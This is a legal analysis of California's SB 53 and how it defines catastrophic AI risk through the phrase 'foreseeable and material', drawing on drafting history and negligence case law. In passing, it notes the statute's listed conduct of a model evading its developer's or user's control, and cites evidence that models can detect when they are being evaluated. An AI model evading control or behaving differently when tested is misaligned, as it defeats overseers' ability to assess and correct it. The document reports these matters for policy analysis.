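# "Foreseeable and material risk": how California's SB 53 defines catastrophic AI risk

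## What does SB 53 say, and where do the words stand in it?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, although The National Law Review notes that some provisions start a year later. SB 53 requires the companies that build these models to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk" and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. It does not license models or forbid anyone to release one.

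SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk opens with the words "a foreseeable and material risk", but the act does not explain either adjective. A danger that is not both foreseeable and material is not a catastrophic risk under the act, so the duties to assess, manage and disclose catastrophic risks do not apply to it.

The approach behind SB 53 is known as "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts AI companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain the means to check them. The report adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

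### Coverage, duties and penalties

The act applies to very few companies, those that develop frontier models. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

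Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset above the 10^26 line. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. LawAI's legal analysis of the act, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, lists two publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and classifies only OpenAI as large. If Epoch AI's projection is roughly right, that list is now out of date.

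Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the transparency report contains little more than basic product information: a website, a contact channel, the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

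Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarize the risk assessments they made under that framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* leads to the filing portal, which is open to the public as well as to developers.

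None of this sets a level of safety. In the last week of the bill's passage, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, and large developers must then follow their own frameworks.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is and is capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that cap is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face no fine under that clause. Retaliation against whistleblowers falls under the Labor Code, where LawAI puts the state's fine at up to $10,000 per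 violation, and the employee can also sue.

### The definition, piece by piece

Section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code packs the definition into one long sentence, followed by three exclusions.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts with "a foreseeable and material risk". Both adjectives modify "risk", so a risk must be both foreseeable and material to count. The same section defines twelve terms, even "model weight" and "property", but it does not define "foreseeable" or "material".

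The risk must also arise from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which covers more than releasing a product. "Use" includes running a model only for the company's own staff, and "storage" presumably includes keeping a trained model's files on a server, where somebody might steal them.

The risk must be that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm, but the activity need not be the only cause or even the main one. The word "will" doesn't require certainty, because it describes the outcome that is at risk of happening. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an overview from the weeks after the signing, contrasts this with the New York bill of the time, which used two phrases that SB 53 does not contain. Under the New York bill, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and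 the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in it.

The harm must also be severe enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough even if no one died, but the act does not define "serious injury". Property can be tangible or intangible, which seems to include data and software, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

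All of that harm must arise "from a single incident", which may make the definition narrower than it looks. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. Those deaths might not count as one incident, so the risk of them might not be catastrophic under the act. The act has no rule for where one incident ends and another begins. If an AI system released a computer worm that spread through thousands of firms over a month, a lawyer could argue that this was one incident or thousands.

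Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

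The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tied this list to the idea of marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee said each item once required expert knowledge. But the list leaves a large gap. LawAI points out that it omits any cyberattack or killing that a human directs the model to carry out, whatever the scale.

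The enacted definition requires both a harm that meets the severity floor and conduct on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum overview presents them as alternatives, joined by "or". Under that reading, any foreseeable and material risk that a model might evade its user's control would be catastrophic, even if nobody was at risk of being hurt.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A hazard described in a public textbook therefore does not count just because a chatbot repeats it, but a developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute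 to the harm". This last exclusion seems to add little, because the main sentence of the definition already requires a material contribution, though by the developer rather than the model.

The exclusions cover "a foreseeable and material risk" from these sources, so a risk can be both foreseeable and material and still fall outside the law. A developer that wants to leave a danger out of its assessments can therefore argue either that an exclusion applies, which an outsider could check against the facts, or that the risk was never foreseeable and material.

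California's Labor Code repeats the definition in its whistleblower protections, with one substantive change. Public.Law's copy of *Labor Code section 1107* replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", a term that has no minimum for computing power. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore raise a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's own disclosure duties cover only its frontier models. The qualifier "foreseeable and material" and the severity floor are the same in both definitions. LawAI calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" for employees and worries that it will deter them from speaking up, since AI risks are new and probabilistic.

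### The several jobs of "material"

The operative parts of the act use "foreseeable" in only one way but "material" and "materially" in at least six, none of which the Legislature defined.

| Phrase | Where it stands | What must be material |
|---|---|---|
| "material risk" | Definition of catastrophic risk | A danger that has not yet come about |
| "materially contribute" | Same definition, and one exclusion | A share in causing the harm |
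| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | One kind of critical safety incident | A rise in danger |
| "material modifications" | Definition of frontier model | Further training, which counts towards the 10^26 operations |
| "material modification" | Duty to keep the framework current | A change to the published framework, which the developer must publish and justify within 30 days |
| "materially false or misleading statement" | Ban on false statements | An error in what a developer tells others |

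All six uses of "material" could be read as "big enough to matter", but the test differs from row to row. For a change to a framework, anyone can compare the two versions and argue about whether the change is material. Whether a false statement is material depends on its effect on the people who read it. Judging a material contribution involves deciding what caused the harm, while judging a material risk involves predicting the future, often from thin evidence.

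The two uses inside the definition are separate tests, and a danger can pass one and fail the other. If an attack is very likely to happen anyway and a model would save the attackers an afternoon's work, the model's contribution is slight. A model could also be decisive in an attack that almost nobody has the means or the wish to attempt. Its contribution would then be large, but the risk might not be material.

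The legislative findings at the start of the act use "material" and "foreseeable" once each, in separate findings, and explain neither. One finding is about balancing the technology's benefits against "the potential for material risks", and the other is about taking due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened before the bill took its final shape, also uses the phrase "material risks", in a passage about strategies to reduce them.

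SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides that a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. It has no equivalent requirement for "material risk". The closest requirement is to describe capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but these need not include any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

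### Harm, risk and probability

A dam above a village of 200 people illustrates the difference between harm, probability and risk. The harm is the flood that would kill them. The probability is the chance that the dam fails in a given year, which an engineer might put at one in 1,000. The risk is the prospect of that flood, taking into account both its size and its likelihood, and it exists even while the dam is holding. If cracks appear, the probability and the risk both rise, but the harm is still 200 deaths. If half the villagers move away, the risk falls even though the dam is as likely to fail as before.

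Accounts of SB 53 often confuse catastrophic risk with the harm that could follow from it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* defines catastrophic risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damages of $1 billion, which describes the harm. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which gave the full definition later in its analysis, first referred to risks that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", without the qualifier "foreseeable and material". The statute distinguishes risk from harm, since it lists harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as one kind of critical safety incident. The risk exists before the harm, and so do the duties to assess and disclose it. If the term meant the harm, a developer would have nothing to assess until the harm had occurred.

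The Legislature set a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, and it gave no state agency the job of setting one. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update certain definitions, but its public comment page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Cal OES can make regulations under the act, but only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. Developers must therefore interpret "foreseeable and material risk" themselves each time they assess a model, and courts will have to interpret it if the Attorney General ever brings a case that depends on the phrase. The act gives courts one general instruction, which is to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

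The definition gives an exact figure for deaths but only the words "foreseeable and material" for the odds. One developer might put the yearly chance of an incident with 51 deaths at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, and the definition has no number to check either estimate against.

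## Why does the law define a risk and not a harm?

SB 53's main duties apply before a model has hurt anyone, so the law has to refer to the future somewhere, but not necessarily in its definitions. The drafters could have defined a catastrophe as an event and then required developers to assess its likelihood. Wiener had written a bill along those lines a year earlier.

### SB 1047: a harm in the definition, a risk in the duty

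The earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Its key term, "critical harm", meant an outcome, such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model had helped someone create. A separate duty contained the likelihood test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later wrote that SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that pose "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harms".

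Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-a-million chance that its model will contribute to a deadly attack. Under SB 1047, the attack would still have been a critical harm, and the developer would have had to decide whether that risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the developer first decides whether the risk is foreseeable and material. If it isn't, none of the duties about catastrophic risk apply to that risk. The likelihood test therefore has a much wider effect in SB 53's definition than it had in SB 1047's ban.

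"Unreasonable" and "material" also set different tests. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what people gain by taking it, so a developer could have argued that a model's benefits justified a sizable danger. Benefits have no obvious bearing on whether a risk is material, because a risk can be material and still be worth taking. "Material" therefore suits a law that makes developers disclose dangers but lets them decide whether to release a model.

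A defined harm was also more useful in SB 1047, because that bill would have made developers liable for harms their models caused, and a liability claim requires that somebody has suffered a loss. SB 53 has no such liability rule. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), by the policy tracker MultiState, reports that Wiener wrote "No liability" at the end of one message announcing the new bill.

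In his veto message, Newsom accepted the case for acting early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected to rules without an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the message, connected his position to what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

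Defining a risk rather than a harm addresses the danger of waiting until harm occurs. The drafters may have wanted the qualifier "foreseeable and material" to address the worry about thin evidence, since it excludes dangers that nobody can foresee or that are too slight to matter. But the phrase originally served a different purpose.

### From a whistleblower bill to a disclosure law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025 and amended it on February 27, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves the amended version, in which the definition of "critical risk" begins with "foreseeable and material".

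The February bill did not require frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports. It contained only a plan for a public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers. It protected employees who told the authorities, or a colleague with power to investigate, that a developer's activities posed a critical risk. They needed only "reasonable cause to believe" this, even if they turned out to be wrong. A warning is most useful before the disaster, so whistleblower protection needs a forward-looking definition for much the same reason as disclosure does. But the qualifier originally determined which warnings the law would protect, and only later what companies had to assess and publish.

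The drafters cannot have taken the phrase from the reports of the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, even though the final report uses the term "material risks". The phrase was already in the bill when the group released its draft report in March 2025 and its final report in June.

In July, Wiener turned the whistleblower bill into a transparency law. The definition changed a good deal between February and September, but all three versions below open with "a foreseeable and material risk".

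| Version of SB 53 | Defined term | Link between developer and harm | Deaths or serious injuries | How the harm must arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27, 2025 | Critical risk | Activity "will result in" the harm | More than 100 | Through a weapon, a cyberattack, criminal conduct by a model, or a model's escape from control |
| July 8, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Activity "will materially contribute to" the harm | More than 100 | From "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability |
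| September 5, 2025 (enacted) | Catastrophic risk | Activity "will materially contribute to" the harm | More than 50 | From "a single incident" involving listed conduct by a model |

The Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 version gives the threshold as 50 people, so the number had fallen before the September 5 amendments. The Assembly had amended the bill twice since July 8, on July 17 and September 2. The change is not in the committee's summary of its July amendments, so it probably came on September 2.

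Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but other changes narrowed it. The July version counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered an attack that a person directed. The gap in coverage of such attacks, which LawAI criticizes, therefore arose in the last two months of drafting. In the same period, the drafters removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which had offered the clearest way to add up deaths that happen at different times.

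One clause of the July version, missing from the act, helps somewhat to clarify the word "material". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required a developer to explain how it excluded any models from its safety protocol because they "do not pose material catastrophic risks". That phrase is redundant, since the bill already defines a catastrophic risk as material. The drafters may have added the extra "material" by oversight, or they may have thought that catastrophic risks vary in degree and that some are too small to address. Oversight seems likelier, because the definition excludes immaterial risks.

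If a deployment "would pose a catastrophic risk", the other clause would have required the developer to publish its reasons for going ahead. So in July the drafters expected that a company might find a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties, release the model anyway and explain why. The enacted law requires a summary of the risk assessment and its results, but it does not explicitly require the developer's reasons for releasing the model.

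### What legislators heard about the phrase

Legislators voted on these words at least twice. The Senate passed the whistleblower version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. In September the Assembly passed the final version by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to it by 29 to 8. If a court finds the phrase ambiguous, it may look at the committee analyses written for those votes, but they do little to clarify it.

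The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the full definition of critical risk twice in its analysis for an April 8 hearing. In discussing the whistleblower provisions, the committee described the term "developer" as "narrowly defined" but did not comment on "foreseeable" or "material". It argued that employees' technical knowledge lets them recognize significant risks that outsiders might miss. That suggests an expert standard for what counts as foreseeable, though the committee was explaining why whistleblowers matter, not how to read the definition.

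The Assembly committee left the qualifier out of its July synopsis and again in September. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses went further in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the Senate's final vote, by telling senators that the bill defined catastrophic risks as "events causing" the deaths or damage, which turns the risk into a harm. In listing what the bill would do, the office did not give the definition.

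These summaries would give a lawyer only a weak argument that the Legislature thought the qualifier unimportant, because staff shorten things when they write a synopsis and courts are reluctant to treat words in a statute as having no effect. The summaries are better evidence that the phrase received little attention.

Outside groups paid it somewhat more attention, and they disagreed about what "material" describes. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote of "risks that could foreseeably and materially contribute to a mass casualty incident" in a letter reproduced in the Assembly floor analysis of the September 5 version. In that wording, "foreseeably" and "materially" both describe the contribution, and the statute's separate test of whether the risk itself is material is missing.

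The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, read "material" as a measure of probability. The earlier floor analysis quotes its complaint that the definition covered models "materially likely" to cause harm and "lacks clear and objective thresholds". The group's letter is not a careful guide to the text, since the July definition does not contain "materially likely" and the group also criticized a cost threshold from the spring version. Still, its complaint about thresholds was fair, and legislators had it before them when they passed the bill with no threshold for probability.

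Three other business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, asked for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower section. By September, that section protected reports of a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The groups called these terms inherently subjective, and the wording added a second vague test to the one already in the definition of catastrophic risk.

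Wiener and his office use "foreseeable" and "material" separately in their statements. In April he spoke of "known and foreseeable risks", and in July he said transparency would help "mitigate material risks". *What They Are Saying*, a press release his office issued after the final vote, credits Newsom's expert group with a framework for guardrails that "reduce material risks". These are ordinary political uses of the words, and they don't establish how likely or how well understood a danger must be.

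The bill had one more public hearing, on September 11, because the Assembly had substantially amended it on the floor. The committee's chair limited testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025), which left little time to discuss what "foreseeable" and "material" mean.

### "Non-trivial": the alternative in Illinois

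Bills in other states used similar wording. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) also defined critical risk as "a foreseeable and material risk", with a minimum of 100 people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (House Bill 3506) instead required "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk". The rest of its opening matches California's February bill almost word for word, including the "development, storage, or deployment" of a model and the "damage to rights in money or property". The three bills were probably drafted from a common template.

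In ordinary English, "non-trivial" is a lower threshold than "material". With more than 100 lives at stake, a developer would struggle to argue that a yearly chance of one in 10,000 is trivial, but could more easily argue that it is not material.

The Illinois bill could set a low threshold for critical risks because its later provisions separated minor risks from serious ones. A developer's protocol had to describe how it excluded models that posed only "limited" critical risks, and at what thresholds it would deem critical risks "intolerable". Whistleblower protection for reports to the Attorney General covered only an "unreasonable or substantial" critical risk. A small danger would therefore count as a critical risk, and the developer would have to explain publicly why it was tolerable. Michigan's bill also required developers to state and justify their thresholds for intolerable risks,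 but only for dangers that already met the "material" test.

SB 53 has no separate test for whether a risk is tolerable. Large developers must describe their capability thresholds, but they do not have to say what level of risk they would refuse to accept. A developer may therefore never have to justify tolerating a danger that fails the "material" test.

The Illinois bill proves that a lower threshold was available to drafters in 2025, but not that California's Legislature considered and rejected it. An interpreter would have a much stronger argument for that if an amendment to SB 53 had replaced "non-trivial" with "material", but the versions from February 27 onwards kept "material".

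On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a different bill from the one that used "non-trivial". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), reports that SB 315 is modeled on California's act and uses "foreseeable and material risk" and a threshold of 50 people. The firm considers the core obligations of New York's frontier AI law closely aligned with those of the other two states. Illinois may have chosen "material" on its merits, or it may have copied a law that developers were already following.

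### What the findings offer an interpreter

The Legislature's findings are part of the enacted text, so they are better evidence of the act's purpose than a press release or a lobbyist's letter. The finding that mentions "material risks", (d) in AGORA's copy of the act, supports reading "material" as "serious enough to justify government action", but it doesn't indicate how probable such a risk must be.

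Finding (p), on due care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, is more useful. The Attorney General could cite the word "scale" to argue that whether a risk is material depends on the size of the possible disaster as well as its likelihood, so a small chance of 100,000 deaths may be material where the same chance of 51 deaths is not. A developer could reply that the finding describes care that the Legislature hoped for but did not require, and that it refers only to foreseeable risks, while the definition requires a risk to be material too.

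In finding (n), the Legislature warns that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. If every catastrophic risk is already material, "significant" either adds nothing or means a higher level of risk. If it means a higher level, "material" must mean something less than "significant", which would support a low threshold for materiality. But findings are often loosely worded, so this one adjective is weak evidence.

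The best argument for a low bar comes from finding (j), where the Legislature wrote that there is "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" that pose catastrophic risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The Legislature knew that the evidence was incomplete. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told it that widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of control were among the "more speculative risks" and still the subject of scientific debate. In a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill's sponsors said that SB 53 aimed to "gather more evidence about" these dangers.

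If a risk were material only once strong evidence or past disasters had established it, developers would not have to assess the dangers that the act was meant to investigate. A court would have good reason to reject that reading. But despite finding (j), a developer could still accept that loss of control is a kind of danger the act covers and conclude that the chance of it from its own model is too small to be material.

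## When is an AI catastrophe foreseeable?

No court has yet interpreted "foreseeable" in SB 53. A judge would probably start with California negligence law, where the word has a long history. But negligence law determines who pays after careless conduct has hurt someone, while SB 53 sets out what companies must assess and publish before anything has gone wrong. The negligence cases are therefore analogies and don't bind a court interpreting a disclosure statute.

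Everyone in California has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. In a negligence suit, a judge may use foreseeability to decide whether that duty covers a type of harm, and a jury may use it to decide whether the defendant was careless. This is one reason court opinions about foreseeability can seem to disagree.

### Three tests from negligence law

In 1974, a drunk driver in Inglewood hit Charles Bigbee in a phone booth 15 feet from a six-lane road. The booth's door had jammed, trapping him inside. The phone company argued that nobody could have foreseen such a crash, but in *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1983), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that a jury could disagree. A risk is foreseeable if "a reasonably thoughtful [person] would take account of it" in deciding what to do. The risk need not be more likely than not, and even a slight possibility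 of injury can count.

The court required only the general character of the harm to be foreseeable, in this case a car striking someone in a phone booth. The driver's misconduct did not excuse the company, because drunk drivers were part of the danger. Another car had hit a booth at the same spot 20 months earlier. That strengthened Bigbee's case, but the court did not treat it as essential.

The Supreme Court of California's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) concerned a Ralphs truck driver who stopped for a snack in an emergency parking area beside a freeway. A pickup veered off the road and hit the trailer, killing the pickup's driver. Ralphs argued that nothing made an accident likely at that spot. The court replied that a judge deciding whether a duty exists should consider the whole category of conduct. The question was whether a vehicle parked beside a freeway might be hit by one that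 leaves the road, regardless of its exact distance from the traffic.

The court also relied on safety guidelines that call for a 30-foot strip, clear of large obstacles, beside freeways. Engineers wrote them because they had anticipated this kind of accident. One passage in *Cabral* favors defendants, however. A court will probably find an injury unforeseeable if it is connected "only distantly and indirectly" to the careless act.

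The Supreme Court of California applied a stricter test in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993). A man had raped an employee in the shop where she worked, and she argued that the shopping center should have hired security patrols. The court ruled that because guards are a heavy burden, an owner must provide them only if violent crime is highly foreseeable. A victim could rarely, if ever, prove that without earlier, similar violent crimes on the same premises. But the court said that less foreseeability may be enough where a precaution is simple or there are strong policy reasons for preventing the harm.

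Justice Mosk dissented, quoting a unanimous 1985 opinion in which the same court had refused to require prior incidents, partly because under such a rule "the first victim always loses".

### A biological attack without precedent

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a dangerous virus, but no attacker has ever used a model this way. Under the test in *Bigbee*, the risk of an attack is almost certainly foreseeable. The developer tested for this danger, which is good evidence that a thoughtful developer would take account of it. The attacker's crime would not give the developer a defense, because such misuse is the hazard at issue.

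The answer is much the same under *Cabral*, because the developer would not have to foresee the particular virus, city or attacker. But the developer could argue that its connection to the deaths is too distant, because the attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials, make the virus and spread it.

A federal trial court in Manhattan, applying New York law, considered a similar argument in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003). The airlines argued that no terrorist had previously used a hijacked plane to destroy buildings. At an early stage of the case, the court held that the airlines could still have foreseen that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people on the ground.

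The airlines had cited rulings in favor of fertilizer companies whose products terrorists had made into bombs. The Manhattan court said those cases were different because the airlines controlled who boarded their planes, while the fertilizer companies had no control over who bought and altered their products. A developer that runs its model on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts, resembles an airline. One that lets anyone download the model's weights is closer to a fertilizer company, although it gave up control by choice. It would be odd if giving up control made a risk less foreseeable, so the distinction makes more sense for deciding who must prevent a harm than for deciding who could foresee it.

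Under *Ann M.*, the answer could change if victims of the attack sued and argued that the developer should never have released the model. A court might then require a high degree of foreseeability and find that the attack was not foreseeable enough because no similar attack had happened before.

Of these California cases, the Court of Appeal's *Lopez v. McDonald's Corp.* (1987) is the closest to an unprecedented mass killing. In 1984 a gunman murdered 21 people in a restaurant in San Ysidro. The area had a high crime rate, and McDonald's had turned down an offer of a security guard at $5.75 an hour. The court accepted that a crime can be foreseeable without prior similar incidents. But it found that a history of mostly theft-related crime did not make a massacre foreseeable, because a massacre was so unlikely that a prudent business would not consider it. The court used the language of *Bigbee*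 but reached the opposite result. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), the Supreme Court of California followed *Ann M.* in a case about a criminal attack on children at a childcare center with no earlier reports of similar crimes.

A developer would cite *Lopez*, but its position would be weaker than McDonald's was, because McDonald's had warnings about ordinary crime, while this developer has test results about the specific danger. SB 53 also requires less than a victim's lawsuit would. A large developer has to assess the risk and publish a summary, but it doesn't have to withhold the model. By the reasoning in *Ann M.*, this lighter burden should require less foreseeability, especially when the harm is mass death. The developer could reply that serious biological testing is expensive and that publishing the results could help attackers. The act partly addresses the second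 point by allowing redactions necessary to protect public safety.

The test in *Bigbee* is also preferable because the Legislature has already decided what burdens SB 53 should impose, so a court has less reason to consider them when it interprets "foreseeable". In negligence law, a court can find a harm foreseeable and still refuse to impose a duty because of the burden. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.*, the Supreme Court of California accepted that an employer's carelessness about COVID-19 at work would foreseeably lead to infections in workers' households, but it refused to recognize a duty to those households because of the "intolerable burden" that duty would impose.

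### Foreseeable by whom, when and in how much detail?

The definition in California Senate Bill 53 does not specify who must be able to foresee the risk. It also uses "foreseeable" alone, where lawyers often write "reasonably foreseeable". The omission is only weak evidence that the definition covers any risk somebody can imagine, however far-fetched, because the court in *Bigbee* used both forms for the same idea.

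"Foreseeable" can be read objectively, to cover any risk a reasonable developer would foresee, or subjectively, to cover only the risks a particular company did foresee. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Staff at one write a memo warning about biological misuse, and staff at the other never think about it. On the subjective reading, only the first company has a catastrophic risk to assess, so it is worse off for having been careful.

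The objective reading fits the text better, because "foreseeable" describes what somebody could foresee, whether or not anybody did. It also fits the negligence cases. In *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2016), the Supreme Court of California cited for comparison an earlier ruling that held therapists to the skill and knowledge ordinary in their profession. A similar standard would compare a frontier developer with other frontier developers, not with the general public. A company's private knowledge could still make more risks foreseeable, since a reasonable developer with alarming test results would take account of them. But a company's ignorance of a risk would not make that risk unforeseeable.

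SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Because honesty alone is not enough there, the rule weakens one defense a developer might offer for the subjective reading. The developer could argue that SB 53 lets companies design their own assessments, so a court should not fault one for missing a danger it honestly never considered.

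Under an objective test, a company must take reasonable care to discover risks, but it need not know everything. In *Ann M.*, the owner had to take reasonable care to discover crime on its land. It had a practice of recording violent crimes, its records contained none, and the court accepted that it had no notice of the earlier incidents. A developer would have a similar defense if it tested a model properly and found nothing, but not if it chose not to look.

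Foreseeability also depends on what was known at the time. *Kesner* arose from the deaths of two people from mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos. Relatives had allegedly carried asbestos fibers home from work on their clothes in the 1970s. The court asked what a thoughtful employer would have considered then. Federal rules from 1972 already required separate lockers for work clothes and street clothes, and a 1965 journal article had documented fatal cases among people whose only exposure was living with an asbestos worker. The employers objected that there had been no scientific consensus about this danger, but the court answered that they had cited no authority requiring one.

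Whether an AI catastrophe is foreseeable can change within months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how quickly the evidence grew in the spring of 2025. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A developer might have called this danger unforeseeable a few years earlier, but could hardly do so after those disclosures.

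A defendant can also make almost any catastrophe look unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. In *Aegis Ins. Servs. Inc. v. 7 World Trade Co.*, another case from the September 11 litigation, the power company Con Edison blamed its losses on negligence connected with 7 World Trade Center. The court asked what the defendants could have foreseen when the building was designed and built. They would have had to imagine terrorists getting weapons through airport screening, hijacking a large plane, turning it around and flying it into a tower. The court called the claimed duty "too farfetched and tenuous", though an appeals court later upheld the dismissal on a different ground. The airlines had lost a similar argument because the court in their case asked a broader question about a later date.

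An AI developer can ask the broad question of whether a model like its own could help somebody cause an epidemic, or a narrower one that also specifies the pathogen, the attacker's training and how the safeguards failed. The narrower question suits a developer that wants to leave the risk out, but *Cabral* supports the broad one.

A developer's own evaluations would usually be the best evidence, because they concern the model in question and show what the company knew. A result that shows no danger is less conclusive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests may underestimate the danger. Published research can show what a reasonable developer should have known, as the 1965 article did for asbestos. Rivals' safety frameworks could also serve as evidence, as the freeway guidelines did in *Cabral*.

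Earlier incidents help show that a catastrophe was foreseeable, but they are not essential and may not have to involve the same company. The court in *Ann M.* left open, in a footnote, whether violent crime at a very similar business nearby could make an attack foreseeable. By analogy, an incident with one company's model might put its rivals on notice. Evidence can also come from theory alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

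### Does finding (j) settle the question?

Finding (j) lists three dangers: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The Attorney General could argue that every developer can foresee these dangers because the Legislature named them in the act.

*Kesner* offers the best support for this argument. The court held that the dangers behind the 1972 asbestos rules were enough to put employers on notice, even though the federal agency had admitted its evidence might not be "as good as scientifically desirable". Since only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, the Attorney General may need only a list of such kinds.

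But the evidence on asbestos was much stronger. After a four-day hearing, the agency wrote that nobody disputed that enough exposure caused cancer. The dispute was about what level was safe. The Legislature recorded only a "concern" about three dangers, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* places among those with "unclear but growing evidence". It adds that some experts think such risks are decades away, while others expect harm to whole societies within a few months.

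Another problem with the argument is that the three dangers in finding (j) overlap with most of the conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the finding made them foreseeable for every frontier model, the word "foreseeable" would exclude very little, a result that courts try to avoid. The definition also concerns the risk from a particular developer's model, while the finding concerns advanced AI in general, so a model with almost no capability in biology does not pose a foreseeable biological risk just because other models might.

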